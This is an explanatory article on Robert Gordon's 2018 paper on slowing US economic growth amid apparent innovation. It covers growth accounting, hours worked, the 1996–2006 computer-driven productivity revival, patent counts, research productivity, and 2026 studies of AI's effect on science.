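# Robert J. Gordon's 2018 paper "Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to Be Accelerating?"

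## What the paper asks and how it measures the slowdown

*Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to Be Accelerating?* is a paper by Robert J. Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, circulated it in April 2018 as Working Paper 24554. Gordon tries to explain why US economic growth fell by more than half after 2006, to 1.4 percent a year. In the same decade, the patent office was issuing patents faster than before, and optimists were announcing a new industrial revolution of robots and artificial intelligence (AI).

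Gordon attributes the slowdown partly to technology. Computers, office software and the internet changed how businesses work, which made productivity, or output per hour worked, grow faster between 1996 and 2006. He argues that this change was largely over by 2006 and that later inventions have added less. He expects AI to spread gradually, without a jump in productivity or mass job losses. But by his figures, more than half of the fall in economic growth after 2006 came from much slower growth in the total hours Americans worked.

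The paper has appeared in three versions. The first, Gordon's *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018), went online in the journal *Explorations in Economic History* on 26 March 2018, a few weeks before the NBER version. The two have almost the same text and an identical main table. NBER circulates working papers for comment without peer review, while in the journal version Gordon thanks an editor and referees. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, issued the third version in July 2018. The journal also published a more optimistic companion paper, *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2018), by Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, who sees no technological reason for growth to slow. Gordon and Mokyr thank each other for comments.

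### The arithmetic of growth

Gordon starts with real GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, adjusted for price changes. From 1950 on, he averages it with real gross domestic income, which measures the same total by adding up what people and firms earn. He then divides output by hours worked to get labour productivity for the total economy, including government. News reports usually quote nonfarm business productivity, which covers private business outside farming and tends to grow faster, so his figures look low by comparison.

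Output is output per hour multiplied by the number of hours. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, at least for small rates:

growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of hours

Hours can likewise be split into hours per person and the number of people. These splits are true by definition, whatever causes growth, so they don't explain why any term rose or fell.

Gordon measures growth between dates when unemployment was about the same: 5.2 percent in 1920, 5.0 percent in 1970, 4.6 percent in 2006 and 4.7 percent in the last quarter of 2016. Output drops in a recession as firms lay people off, then rebounds as they hire again, so measuring from the bottom of a slump to the top of a boom would count the rebound as progress. The final decade includes the deep recession of 2008–09, but unemployment was similar at its start and end.

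This method has a weakness, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Someone who gave up in 2010 is no longer counted as unemployed and instead appears in Gordon's figures as a fall in hours per person, which he treats as part of the long-run trend. If many such people were going to come back later, he has mistaken a slow recovery for a permanent change. He thinks little of this effect was left by 2017.

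Gordon's main table gives these growth rates, in percent a year, with the changes in percentage points (the plain difference between two rates):

| | Output | Output per hour | Hours of work | Hours per person | Population aged 16 and over | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–70 | 3.71 | 2.82 | 0.89 | −0.36 | 1.25 | 2.46 |
| 1970–2006 | 3.17 | 1.75 | 1.42 | 0.00 | 1.42 | 1.75 |
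| 2006–16 | 1.35 | 0.97 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Change after 1970 | −0.54 | −1.07 | +0.53 | +0.36 | +0.17 | −0.71 |
| Change after 2006 | −1.82 | −0.78 | −1.04 | −0.62 | −0.42 | −1.40 |

An economy growing at 3.17 percent a year is about 37 percent larger after a decade, compared with about 14 percent larger at a growth rate of 1.35 percent.

Productivity growth fell further after 1970 than after 2006. The earlier fall reduced GDP growth less because hours worked grew faster, which offset about half of it, as the baby-boom generation reached working age and many women took paid jobs. After 2006, growth in both productivity and hours fell. Output growth dropped by 1.82 percentage points, of which 0.78 points (43 percent) came from productivity and 1.04 points (57 percent) from hours.

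Gordon describes this split in more than one way. He writes in the NBER abstract that "only half" of the slowdown comes from productivity, and in the July version's abstract that the decline is "divided equally" between hours and output per hour. In the conclusion he writes "less than half", which is the wording that matches the table's figures.

The split also depends a good deal on the baseline. Output growth in 2006–16 was 2.36 points lower than in 1920–70, and productivity accounts for 1.85 of those points, or 78 percent. Hours appear to matter more than productivity only in the comparison with 1970–2006, when the labour force was growing unusually fast. For output per person, which removes the effect of population growth, productivity accounts for 0.78 of the 1.40 points lost after 2006, a little more than half. The table is therefore still consistent with productivity being the main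 reason growth slowed over the past century, though productivity cannot account for the whole slowdown in 2006–16.

In the last column, Gordon points to a "stunning seven-fold decline" in the growth of output per person, from 2.46 to 0.35. "Person" here means someone aged 16 or over, but he seems to have used the total population for the earliest decades, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

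### Why GDP growth matters as well as productivity

Gordon starts from the proposition that GDP growth matters in its own right because it funds schools, ageing infrastructure, and Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older Americans. He accepts that population looks irrelevant at first sight. Economists who study living standards usually focus on output per person, and a country's GDP can grow slowly simply because its population does.

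This is most convincing for the pensions. A country with fewer children needs fewer schools, but the people who are about to retire already exist, and slower population growth leaves fewer workers to support each of them. The point has come up again since. In a February 2026 article on the shrinking workforce, Fortune (2026) observed that AI "doesn't pay taxes", so that fewer people means a smaller tax base even if machines make the remaining workers more productive. (Governments could of course tax the profits.)

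Gordon's other argument is that when few new workers arrive, firms put up fewer buildings and buy fewer machines, which slows the spread of the latest technology because it comes into use through new equipment. It is harder to say how much weight this argument deserves, because firms also have fewer new workers to equip. Each worker need not end up with less capital, though that capital may be older.

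### Causes that better technology would not remove

Much of the paper concerns population, work, inequality and schooling. Gordon argues that these would hold back growth, or the share of it that reaches most households, even if inventors had kept up their old pace.

Population growth accounts for 0.42 points of the slowdown after 2006. Gordon blames falling fertility, rising death rates in some groups and lower immigration, without estimating how much each contributed. The fall in fertility he cites, from 2.1 to 1.8 children per woman between 2007 and 2015, came too late to contribute, because the table counts only people aged 16 and over and the missing births could begin to affect that population only from about 2023. Rising death rates probably had little effect either, though the trend is alarming. Among white Americans aged 50–54 with no more than a high-school education, the death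 rate rose by 1.6 percent a year from 1999 to 2015, while the rate for that age group in ten European countries fell by 2.1 percent a year. Lower immigration fits the dates better. The foreign-born population grew by 1.1 million a year in the 1990s, or 0.37 percent of the total population, and by 630,000 a year in 2010–16, or 0.20 percent.

The larger part of the fall in hours, 0.62 points, comes from hours per person. Most of that reflects labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. Participation rose from 58.8 percent in 1965 to 67.1 percent in the late 1990s, largely because more women took jobs. It was 66.0 percent in 2007 and 62.8 percent in 2015–17. Gordon attributes 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost since 2007 to the retirement of the baby boomers. In a footnote, he says he prefers this estimate to an earlier one, which attributed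 only 46 percent of the decline up to mid-2014 to ageing, because it has three more years of data.

The remaining 0.7 points come mostly from men aged 25 to 54, especially those without a college education. Gordon cites the loss of steady middle-income jobs. Those jobs disappeared partly because machines replaced workers, so better technology could make matters worse. Policy might do more to bring people into the labour force. In Canada, where the government cut taxes on two-earner families and supported child care and parental leave, 82.2 percent of women aged 25 to 54 were in the labour force in 2016, compared with 74.3 percent in the United States.

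The outlook for hours worked is now weaker than Gordon expected in 2018. He relied on a Census Bureau projection that the population aged 18 to 64 would grow by 0.38 percent a year for 25 years. In AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), Stan Veuger, Wendy Edelberg and Tara Watson estimate that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave the country than enter it in 2026. At the midpoint of that range, the total population would shrink by about 115,000, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time*. "We've taken labor force growth largely off the table," Edelberg told Brown. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by a million people over the year to November.

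Participation was down to 61.8 percent that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). In February, the Congressional Budget Office had projected that it would still be 61.9 percent in 2036 (CBO, 2026). However, the St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026) attributes most of the decline in the first half of 2026 to a statistical correction and ageing, though participation among people of prime working age also dropped sharply.

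If hours worked stop growing, GDP can grow only as fast as productivity. To match the GDP growth of 1970–2006, productivity would then have to grow 3.17 percent a year, but it averaged only 2.82 percent in the best fifty years of Gordon's record. Technology could in principle make up for the lack of growth in hours, but it would have to raise productivity faster than electricity and the car did.

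Inequality affects who gets the output, but it is not part of the growth calculation. When most of the gains go to the top, mean income (the total divided by the number of people) grows faster than median income (the income of the person in the middle). Census Bureau household figures show that mean real income grew by 0.75 percent a year from 1970 to 2014, while the median grew by 0.28 percent.

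Those figures leave out taxes and most government benefits, so Gordon uses estimates by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that include them. After taxes and benefits, average income grew by 1.30 percent a year over the same period and the income of the bottom 90 percent by 0.97 percent, a gap of 0.33 points. He compares that gap with the 0.35 percent growth of output per person in 2006–16 and concludes that the bottom 90 percent gained virtually nothing in that decade. The comparison is rough because 0.33 is an average over 44 years. For 2000–14 the same estimates give a gap of 0.25 points after tax and 0.41 before. Using those gaps instead would imply anything from a very small gain to a very small loss, so his conclusion holds either way.

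Education, unlike the other causes, affects growth through productivity. Better-schooled workers produce more per hour, but a country can move its population from primary school to high school only once. Average schooling rose from 7.6 years in 1915 to 12.5 in 1980, or 0.8 percent a year, and then to 14.0 in 2016, or 0.3 percent a year. Gordon doubts that college will make up for this slowdown, because the wage advantage of a degree has stopped growing while the real price of higher education has risen to 4.3 times its 1975 level. Mokyr disagrees about education's prospects and expects digital technology and AI to improve teaching, so slower growth in schooling may be the only listed cause that better technology could ease.

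Economists estimate education's contribution to growth by weighting each educational group by its average wage, measuring how fast the resulting index of worker quality rises, and multiplying that rate by labour's share of national income. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found this way that education added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–80 and 0.26 in 1980–2005. Dale Jorgenson and colleagues estimated 0.25 for 1990–2014 and forecast 0.10 for 2014–24. Most of the measured decline therefore came around 1980, and the drop to 0.10 was still a forecast when Gordon wrote. Education can explain a modest part of the productivity slowdown after 1970 but hardly any of the 0.78 points lost after 2006, which Gordon turns to the digital revolution to explain.

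## The productivity revival of 1996–2006 and why it ended

American productivity growth did not decline steadily after 1970. It slumped for about 25 years, recovered for a decade and then slumped again, and Gordon builds his explanation around the recovery. He compares the United States with Western Europe (the fifteen countries in the European Union before its 2004 enlargement) and with Developed East Asia, his name for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Labour productivity grew at these rates, in percent a year:

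| | 1950–70 | 1970–96 | 1996–2006 | 2006–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.61 | 1.50 | 2.38 | 0.93 |
| Western Europe | 4.76 | 2.73 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| Developed East Asia | 6.71 | 3.47 | 2.47 | 1.45 |

(The last American figure differs from the 0.97 in Gordon's main table because here he uses the whole of 2016, not just its final quarter.)

Europe and East Asia grew very fast before 1970 because they were rebuilding after the war and adopting inventions that American firms already used. Their growth fell in every later period. Only the United States had a revival, in which growth rose by 0.88 percentage points.

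Other accounts end the revival earlier. Wellisz (2017), in *Prophet of Pessimism*, a profile of Gordon for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, dated the burst of growth to 1996–2004. Nine months after the NBER paper, Gordon and Sayed (2019) used the same dates in *Prospects for a Revival in U.S. Productivity Growth* and put growth in that period at 2.62 percent a year. The lower average for 1996–2006 suggests that growth had already slowed by 2005, so 2004 is probably the better end date for the boom. The year 2006 suits Gordon's method because unemployment was then about as low as in late 2016.

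The date chosen for the end of the boom affects which causes can explain the slowdown. If the boom ended in 2004, the slowdown began well before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started it. A comparison that begins in 2006 makes it harder to separate the slowdown from the crisis.

### What computers changed

The change in office work behind Gordon's explanation began with mainframe computers in the 1960s and sped up after 1980 as personal computers spread. Authors began typing and correcting their own drafts, which secretaries had spent much of their time retyping. Spreadsheets did at once the sums that people had worked out one at a time on mechanical calculators. Electronic catalogues replaced file cards in libraries and enormous printed catalogues in car-parts departments, and they also showed how many items were in stock. The internet replaced many trips to the library,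 and surveys and questionnaires moved from paper to screens.

A change like this raises the level of productivity only once. A firm that stops retyping its letters produces more per hour from then on, but it cannot make the same gain again the following year. Firms computerised at different times, so productivity growth across the economy stayed high while the change was spreading and then dropped back.

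Gordon thinks computerisation was largely over by 2006. Offices had their computers, software and internet connections by then, and Google, Amazon and Wikipedia were already much as they were when he wrote the paper. He regards the smartphones and tablets that came afterwards as mainly consumer goods. This evidence is fairly thin, and the argument may be circular, since the clearest sign that computerisation had largely ended is the slowdown he wants to explain.

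The labour market offers a more independent check. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that demand for cognitive work in the United States stopped rising and began to fall around 2000. They treat information technology as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. During the investment stage, firms need many skilled people to install the new systems. Once the technology matures, they need fewer, though still more than before it arrived. As demand fell, highly skilled workers took less demanding jobs, displacing less educated workers.

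Gordon adds that the share of employed 25-year-old graduates in jobs that did not require a degree rose from 36 percent in 2000 to 46 percent in 2009–11. The recession made first jobs hard to find in those years, so it must account for some of the increase, but Beaudry, Green and Sand found that the displacement had begun before 2008.

Their turning point comes at least four years before productivity growth slowed, and Gordon doesn't explain the gap. A lag is plausible. Earlier research by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh attributed the productivity growth of 1995–2000 to industries that made digital technology and that of 2000–05 to industries that used it, so firms may have kept learning to use their computers after the surge in purchases ended. Weaker demand for skilled workers supports the idea that the technology had matured, but it is only indirect evidence about productivity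 and doesn't show how much growth was lost as a result.

### A narrower revolution

The Second Industrial Revolution also consisted of one-time changes. Americans could move from farms to cities only once, and travel went from "the hoof and sail of 1820" to the Boeing 707 of 1958 and has not become faster since. But Gordon argues that there were many more of these changes and that they affected almost every kind of work, so their effects took fifty years to spread through the economy. Computers transformed office work in every industry but did much less for physical work in manufacturing, construction, mining, utilities and transport. He thinks they also did little for education and health care, where labour is hard to save, so costs tend to rise with wages elsewhere.

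The digital boom raised productivity much less than the Second Industrial Revolution did. An extra 0.88 percentage points of growth a year for ten years leaves productivity about 9 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. (With the 2004 end date and a starting rate of 1.27 percent, the boom is shorter but stronger, and the gain is about 13 percent.) Fifty years of growth at 2.82 percent, the rate for 1920–70, multiplies productivity by about four, compared with about two at 1.50 percent. By this estimate, the Second Industrial Revolution left productivity some 90 percent higher, seven to ten times the digital gain. This slightly overstates the effect of the older inventions, because faster growth in schooling contributed to the 2.82 percent.

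Gordon also argues that the digital revolution did less for everyday life. According to Wellisz, he shows pictures of a smartphone and a toilet in his talks and asks which one people would rather give up. That is a good question about living standards, but it has little to do with labour productivity, which excludes most of the benefit of having a toilet at home. The technology's effect on productivity depends on how many industries it changed and by how much.

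Industry figures in Gordon and Sayed's later paper, *Transatlantic Technologies* (2020), mostly support this claim. Productivity in construction fell by about 1 percent a year before, during and after the revival. Productivity growth did not speed up in mining, utilities or transport either. Education and health care improved, but only modestly. Productivity growth in education went from negative to 0.87 percent, while productivity in health care kept falling, but more slowly.

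Manufacturing is the exception. Its productivity growth nearly doubled, from 2.85 percent a year in 1977–95 to 5.53 percent in 1995–2005. Much of that came from the computer hardware industry, where productivity grew by 17.57 percent a year, even if using computers did little for the rest of manufacturing.

### Why growth fell below its old rate

Productivity growth fell from 2.38 percent during the revival to 0.93 percent afterward. If computers gave productivity a temporary boost, the end of the digital revolution can explain a return to about 1.50 percent, but something else has to account for the remaining 0.57 percentage points.

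The end of the revival accounts for about a third of the overall slowdown. Productivity growth after 2006 was 0.78 percentage points below the 1970–2006 average, but the revival had raised that average from 1.50 to 1.75 percent, so its end explains about 0.25 of the 0.78 points. The rest is a fall below the growth rate of the earlier slump. By 2016 this weaker growth had cancelled about two-thirds of the digital gain, leaving productivity only about 3 percent higher than if it had grown steadily at 1.50 percent since 1996.

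The size of the unexplained fall depends on the dates and on which parts of the economy are included. The "market economy" in the last row leaves out public services, education, health care and real estate.

| | Before | Revival | After | Fall below the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon (2018), total economy | 1.50 (1970–96) | 2.38 (1996–2006) | 0.93 (2006–16) | 0.57 |
| Gordon and Sayed (2019), total economy | 1.27 (1973–95) | 2.62 (1996–2004) | 1.04 (2005–18) | 0.23 |
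| Gordon and Sayed (2020), total economy | 1.11 (1977–95) | 2.17 (1995–2005) | 0.87 (2005–15) | 0.24 |
| Gordon and Sayed (2020), market economy | 1.54 (1977–95) | 2.89 (1995–2005) | 0.86 (2005–15) | 0.68 |

The 2019 dates reduce the fall from 0.57 to 0.23 points, mostly because they start the earlier slump in 1973, which excludes the faster growth of the early 1970s. For the total economy, maturity may therefore leave less of the slowdown unexplained than the 2018 figures imply. But the fall is largest in the market economy, where the digital revolution should have mattered most. In a column about their 2020 paper, Gordon and Sayed themselves present it as a puzzle that growth crashed "to below its pre-1995 rate".

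The timing also fits this explanation poorly. In their 2019 paper, Gordon and Sayed calculate that productivity grew by only 0.53 percent a year between the third quarters of 2010 and 2018, slower than in any other eight-year period since the war. Since growth averaged 1.04 percent over 2005–18, it must have averaged nearly 1.8 percent from 2005 to 2010, faster than before the revival. The recession inflated that figure, because firms cut hours more sharply than output in 2009. Even so, most of the shortfall seems to have come after 2010, several years after the change in office work was supposedly complete.

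One possible answer, which Gordon does not spell out, is that the old rate already included some gains from computers. He says offices had been computerising since the 1960s. When computerisation ended, growth would have lost those earlier gains as well as the extra ones from the boom, and so settled below 1.50 percent. But economists struggled to find the earlier gains. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

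### Which industries sped up and slowed down

In the 2020 paper, Gordon and Sayed tested the digital explanation on 27 American industries from 1977 to 2015. They counted an industry as a heavy user of information and communication technology (ICT) if it put an above-median share of its investment into computers, software and communications equipment in 1991–95. They compared how much productivity growth changed in heavy and light users, and treated ICT-producing industries separately.

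After 1995, productivity growth increased by 1.64 percentage points more in industries that used ICT heavily than in those that used it lightly. After 2005, it fell by 1.55 points more in the heavy users. The differences were larger in services, at 2.41 and 2.66 points, and absent from goods industries other than computer hardware. Productivity growth sped up during the revival in finance, wholesale and retail trade, and professional services, which were among the heaviest users. These results fit Gordon's account of a change in office work well. The evidence linking the later slowdown to ICT use is less secure, because the extra slowdown among heavy users shrinks to 0.96 points and is no longer statistically significant when Gordon and Sayed measure use by how much ICT equipment contributed to an industry's growth.

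They also found that the direct contribution of having more ICT equipment per hour of work was 0.32 of the revival's 1.06 points, less than a third. They think much of the remaining effect came from firms reorganising their work around the equipment. Such gains appear in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. This part also rose and fell more among the heavy users.

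Computers cannot explain all of the productivity growth in those years, though. Seven goods industries that gained little from ICT, including farming, oil refining and chemicals, also had productivity growth of more than 3 percent a year in 1995–2005. In all of them except textiles and clothing, growth was faster than before. Together they make up about 13 percent of the market economy, which is too little to have produced the revival by themselves.

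These industries matter more for the slowdown. Among goods producers that made light use of ICT, growth rose by 0.95 percentage points after 1995 and then fell by 1.63 points after 2005. The maturing of office computers does not naturally explain a slump in farming or oil refining. Growth also fell in services that used ICT heavily, from 1.47 percent before the revival to 0.52 percent after it. The shortfall therefore seems to have at least two parts. Lost gains from earlier computerisation might explain the part in services, but the part in goods needs another explanation.

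### Why Europe missed the revival

Only the United States had a productivity boom, which is odd because European firms could buy the same computers. Gordon suggests that the digital gains in Europe and East Asia were spread over a longer period. He concedes that the reasons the American gains were concentrated in a single decade are "not well understood".

Two years later, Gordon and Sayed combined ten Western European countries and found that their productivity growth fell from 2.21 percent a year in 1977–95 to 1.26 percent in 1995–2005, and then to 0.63 percent. With the American mix of industries, Europe's growth in 1995–2005 would have been only 1.28 percent, so its industry mix was not the problem. European industries devoted about as large a share of their investment to ICT as American ones did, but their ICT equipment contributed only about half as much to growth.

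Europe also got less out of the technology it had. Gordon and Sayed used their statistical model to predict American growth in 1995–2005 under European conditions. The prediction fell from 2.20 percent to 1.96 percent with Europe's lower ICT contributions, to 1.78 percent with American ICT contributions but Europe's weaker response to them, and to 1.69 percent with both. Europe actually achieved 1.26 percent, so the model explains only a little more than half of the gap.

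Some of the rest comes from particular industries. Productivity in European hardware manufacturing grew by a respectable 4.78 percent a year, but the American rate was 17.57 percent. In wholesale and retail trade, it grew by 1.81 percent in Europe and 4.33 percent in the United States, where large out-of-town stores had spread faster and made better use of the technology.

This answer creates a problem for the maturity argument. If Europe largely missed the digital boost, its growth should have slowed little when the boost ended, yet it halved after 2005. Gordon and Sayed conclude that innovation in general had been doing less and less to raise productivity in both Europe and the United States. That would also apply to the American goods industries that used few computers. But this claim is much broader than the one about offices, and the productivity figures alone cannot establish it, because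 the shared slowdown could have other causes, including the financial crisis and the weak investment that followed.

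## Why more patents did not bring faster growth

The growth in patents seems to conflict with the view that innovation has been doing less and less to raise productivity. Gordon reports that the number of US patents issued grew by an average of 17.4 percent per decade between 1956 and 1996, by 24.2 percent between 1996 and 2006, and by 27.9 percent between 2006 and 2016. Productivity growth also sped up in 1996–2006, so the paradox in his title concerns the final decade, when patents grew even faster but productivity growth fell sharply.

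### What the patent figures measure

Gordon cites a Patent Office table that lists the number of the first utility patent (one that covers an invention, rather than a design or plant) issued each year. The office has numbered these patents in order since 1836, so each number is roughly the total issued up to then. FindLaw's *Issue Year and Patent Numbers Since 1836*, a 1999 copy of the table, lists 2,728,913 for 1956 and 5,479,658 for 1996. HistoricIP's list continues with 6,981,282 for 2006 and 9,226,437 for 2016.

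Dividing the 2016 number by the 2006 number gives 1.322, and the natural logarithm of 1.322 is 0.279, or 27.9 percent. The same calculation gives 24.2 percent for 1996–2006 and 17.4 percent per decade for 1956–96. All three match, so Gordon almost certainly measured the logarithmic growth of all the patents ever issued. His wording suggests the number issued per year, which grew much faster:

| Growth in percent | 1956–96, per decade | 1996–2006 | 2006–16 |
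|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, logarithmic (Gordon's figures) | 17.4 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Running total, ordinary percentage | 19.0 | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Patents issued per year | about 24 | 58 | 74 |

The last row uses Patent Office data from FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents*, which show 109,646 patents in 1996, 173,771 in 2006 and 303,051 in 2016. That series starts in 1992, so the 1956 figure is the first patent number of 1957 minus the first patent number of 1956. FindLaw warns that this method is inexact because the office left some numbers unused.

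The running total of patents can reasonably be compared with productivity if new technology builds on everything that came before. But the total changes slowly, and Gordon's use of it makes his paradox look milder than it is.

It is less certain that patenting accelerated after 2006. The US patent office issued about 0.92 million patents in 1986–95, 1.50 million in 1996–2005 and 2.25 million in 2006–15, so growth slowed from 64 percent between the first two periods to 50 percent between the last two. Much of the later growth came between 2009 and 2014, when annual grants rose from 167,349 to 300,678. Patents enter the count when the office approves them, so this rise may partly reflect faster processing of old applications. Patenting has since levelled off. StatNano's *Total patents in USPTO (Patent)* lists 392,617 patents of all types in 2019 and 378,766 in 2025, a period in which AI improved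 greatly.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. The invention must be new but need not be valuable, so a minor change to a phone counts the same as the transistor. Firms also take out patents to bargain with competitors or deter them. According to FRED, 143,724 of the 2016 patents, fewer than half, had a first-named inventor living in the United States. American firms can also use foreign inventions, but the total is a poor measure of American inventiveness.

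Mokyr notes that annual patent grants grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1997 to 2015, but he thinks patent counts and total factor productivity are both flawed measures of innovation. Gordon accepts that the pace of innovation is "frenetic" and asks why it has had so little effect, rather than dismissing the paradox as a problem with the counts.

### Ideas that cost more and save less labour

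His first answer is that important ideas take more and more work to find. He relies on a 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divide technical progress into two parts:

rate of technical progress = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the draft, keeping up that pace took 15 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to a fifteenth of its old level. (In the version published in 2020, the increase in researchers was more than 18-fold.) They also found sharp declines in research productivity in agriculture and medicine.

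This measure counts every doubling as the same amount of progress, whether it adds a few thousand transistors or several billion. That is demanding but fair, because economic growth is also a percentage. The timing is a bigger difficulty, since research productivity in chips was also falling during the 1996–2006 boom, and progress continued because firms kept hiring researchers. Such a long decline might help explain why growth has been slower since 1970. It doesn't explain a sudden drop after 2006 unless research effort also stopped growing fast enough to offset it, which Gordon doesn't show.

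Gordon cites the biologist Jan Vijg, who pointed out in 2011 that the cost of developing a drug had risen sharply. Most new drugs treated fairly rare conditions, while the most prescribed drugs for common diseases were at least twenty years old. This is consistent with diminishing returns, since a new drug has less to improve on when the old one already works well. The pattern has less to do with output per hour, because better medicines mostly benefit patients' health.

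Gordon's second answer is that much new technology saves little labour, even if it works very well. He names molecular biology, new materials and renewable energy. Solar panels and wind turbines reduce the number of people needed to generate electricity, but distributing it and repairing the lines takes at least as many people as before. He gives no figures for this, and cheap electricity could still raise productivity in the industries that use it.

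Mokyr gives a similar example, in which a power company replaces a fossil-fuel plant that makes electricity for 15 cents a kilowatt-hour with a wind farm that makes it for 15.5 cents. Total factor productivity, as economists normally calculate it, falls by about 3 percent. Yet the wind farm avoids climate damage that was never counted in the national accounts as a cost of the old plant. Gordon and Mokyr largely agree on how renewable energy affects the statistics, but disagree about whether that makes it a weak innovation.

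### Whether AI makes research cheaper

AI could reverse the decline in research productivity by doing some of the researchers' work. Several 2026 studies, most of them by companies that sell AI, looked at how scientists use it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research.

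If AI saves a scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week, the scientist can do about a fifth more work, which is a large gain for such a new technology. But a fifteenfold fall since the 1970s is a decline of roughly 6 percent a year, which would cancel a one-time gain of a fifth in about three years. AI would have to keep saving more time to outpace the decline.

The time saved may also overstate the gain in discoveries. Gamble (2026) reported in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, that nearly half of the scientists surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI was helping less in the laboratory than elsewhere in research. Researchers interviewed for Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) discussed how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Scientists'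 use of ChatGPT also leans towards work outside the laboratory. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of 1,819 academic scientists, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

AI doesn't yet do much to reduce the backlog either. According to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), AI seldom proposes that an expected effect is absent or flags a weak idea. The scientists in that survey knew AI had written the hypotheses, which may have influenced their ratings.

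Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and set out scenarios for faster research. In those scenarios, AI takes over 27 to 52 percent of the hours in a new research project, with a median of 38 percent, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. If AI did 38 percent of the work, the same researchers could complete about 1.6 times as many projects. If AI automated every task, output could reach 16 times its present level.

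That last figure is about the size of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors found for computer chips. So AI already seems to be lowering the cost of research somewhat, but reversing the whole decline would require nearly full automation of research, including laboratory tests.

### The next fifty years

Mokyr was optimistic about research long before these studies. He argues that science keeps producing better tools for research, which lead to inventions nobody had planned. The telescope and microscope did this in the seventeenth century, and he expects fast computers and lasers to do it now. The cost of sequencing a genome, for instance, fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015. He answers the complaint that inventors have already made the easy discoveries by arguing that better tools put harder ones within reach.

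He concludes that technology could change life "in the foreseeable future" as much as it did in the century and a half since the American Civil War. Gordon tests this by turning it into a growth rate. He takes the foreseeable future to be 50 years and uses productivity as the measure of change. Productivity has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since 1865. For small rates, total growth is roughly the annual rate times the number of years, so matching 150 years of growth in 50 requires three times the rate:

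2 percent × 150 years = 6 percent × 50 years

With compounding, either side multiplies productivity by a little under twenty. Gordon calls growth of 6 percent a year "astounding"; it would be more than double the 2.82 percent of 1920–70.

The arithmetic is right, but Gordon chose the 50-year period "for the sake of argument". Over a century, the required rate would be 3 percent, only slightly above the U.S. rate in 1920–70. Mokyr names no period or growth rate, so his prediction is hard to prove wrong. He also wrote about changes to life, and in his own paper he objects to Gordon's use of productivity as a "metric of transformation".

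Mokyr also objects that a pessimist can't worry about both machines replacing workers and stagnant productivity. But both can happen at once. If a factory automates and its former workers move to less productive jobs, productivity can rise in the factory and barely change in the economy as a whole. Still, anyone who expects automation to destroy jobs on a large scale should also expect faster productivity growth.

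### What the productivity statistics leave out

The dispute depends partly on how much of technology's benefit the statistics capture. In Mokyr's view, GDP suits a "wheat-and-steel economy", but services now make up 70 to 80 percent of output, and their quality is hard to measure. New products enter the price index only once people spend a good deal on them. The average supermarket stocked 8,948 products in 1975 and almost 47,000 in 2008, but statistics on total spending don't show the value of the extra choice.

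A constant error of this sort would make growth look too low in every period, but it would not make growth appear to slow. Mokyr argues that the error has grown. Health care rose from 13.1 percent of GDP in 1995 to 17.1 percent in 2014, so if statisticians miss the same amount of improvement in medicine each year, they now miss more of the economy's growth. He adds that past growth looks too high because nobody subtracted the damage from pollution, leaded petrol and overfishing. Correcting for that would also make the slowdown smaller, though he doesn't know by how much.

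Gordon replies that measurement error doesn't fit the history. By his figures, American productivity growth fell by 1.11 percentage points after 1970, rose by 0.88 after 1996 and fell by 1.45 after 2006. To explain these changes, measurement would have had to get worse, then better, then worse again. But measurement methods stayed fairly constant, and where they changed they improved. In the 1990s a commission on which Gordon served found that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percent a year, which makes real growth look too low. Statisticians have worked on the problem since.

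This rules out measurement error as the explanation for all three changes. But the slump and revival could be real while the statistics exaggerate the slowdown that followed, which is closer to what Mokyr suggests. Testing that possibility requires estimates of the measurement error before and after the revival.

Gordon cites a 2016 paper by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf on computers and communications equipment. Official price indexes miss some of the improvement in this equipment, so output figures understate how much of it the United States produces. But the country made less of it, relative to GDP, after 2004, so correcting the error raises growth before 2004 more than growth afterwards. The correction makes the slowdown in business productivity about 0.3 percentage points larger.

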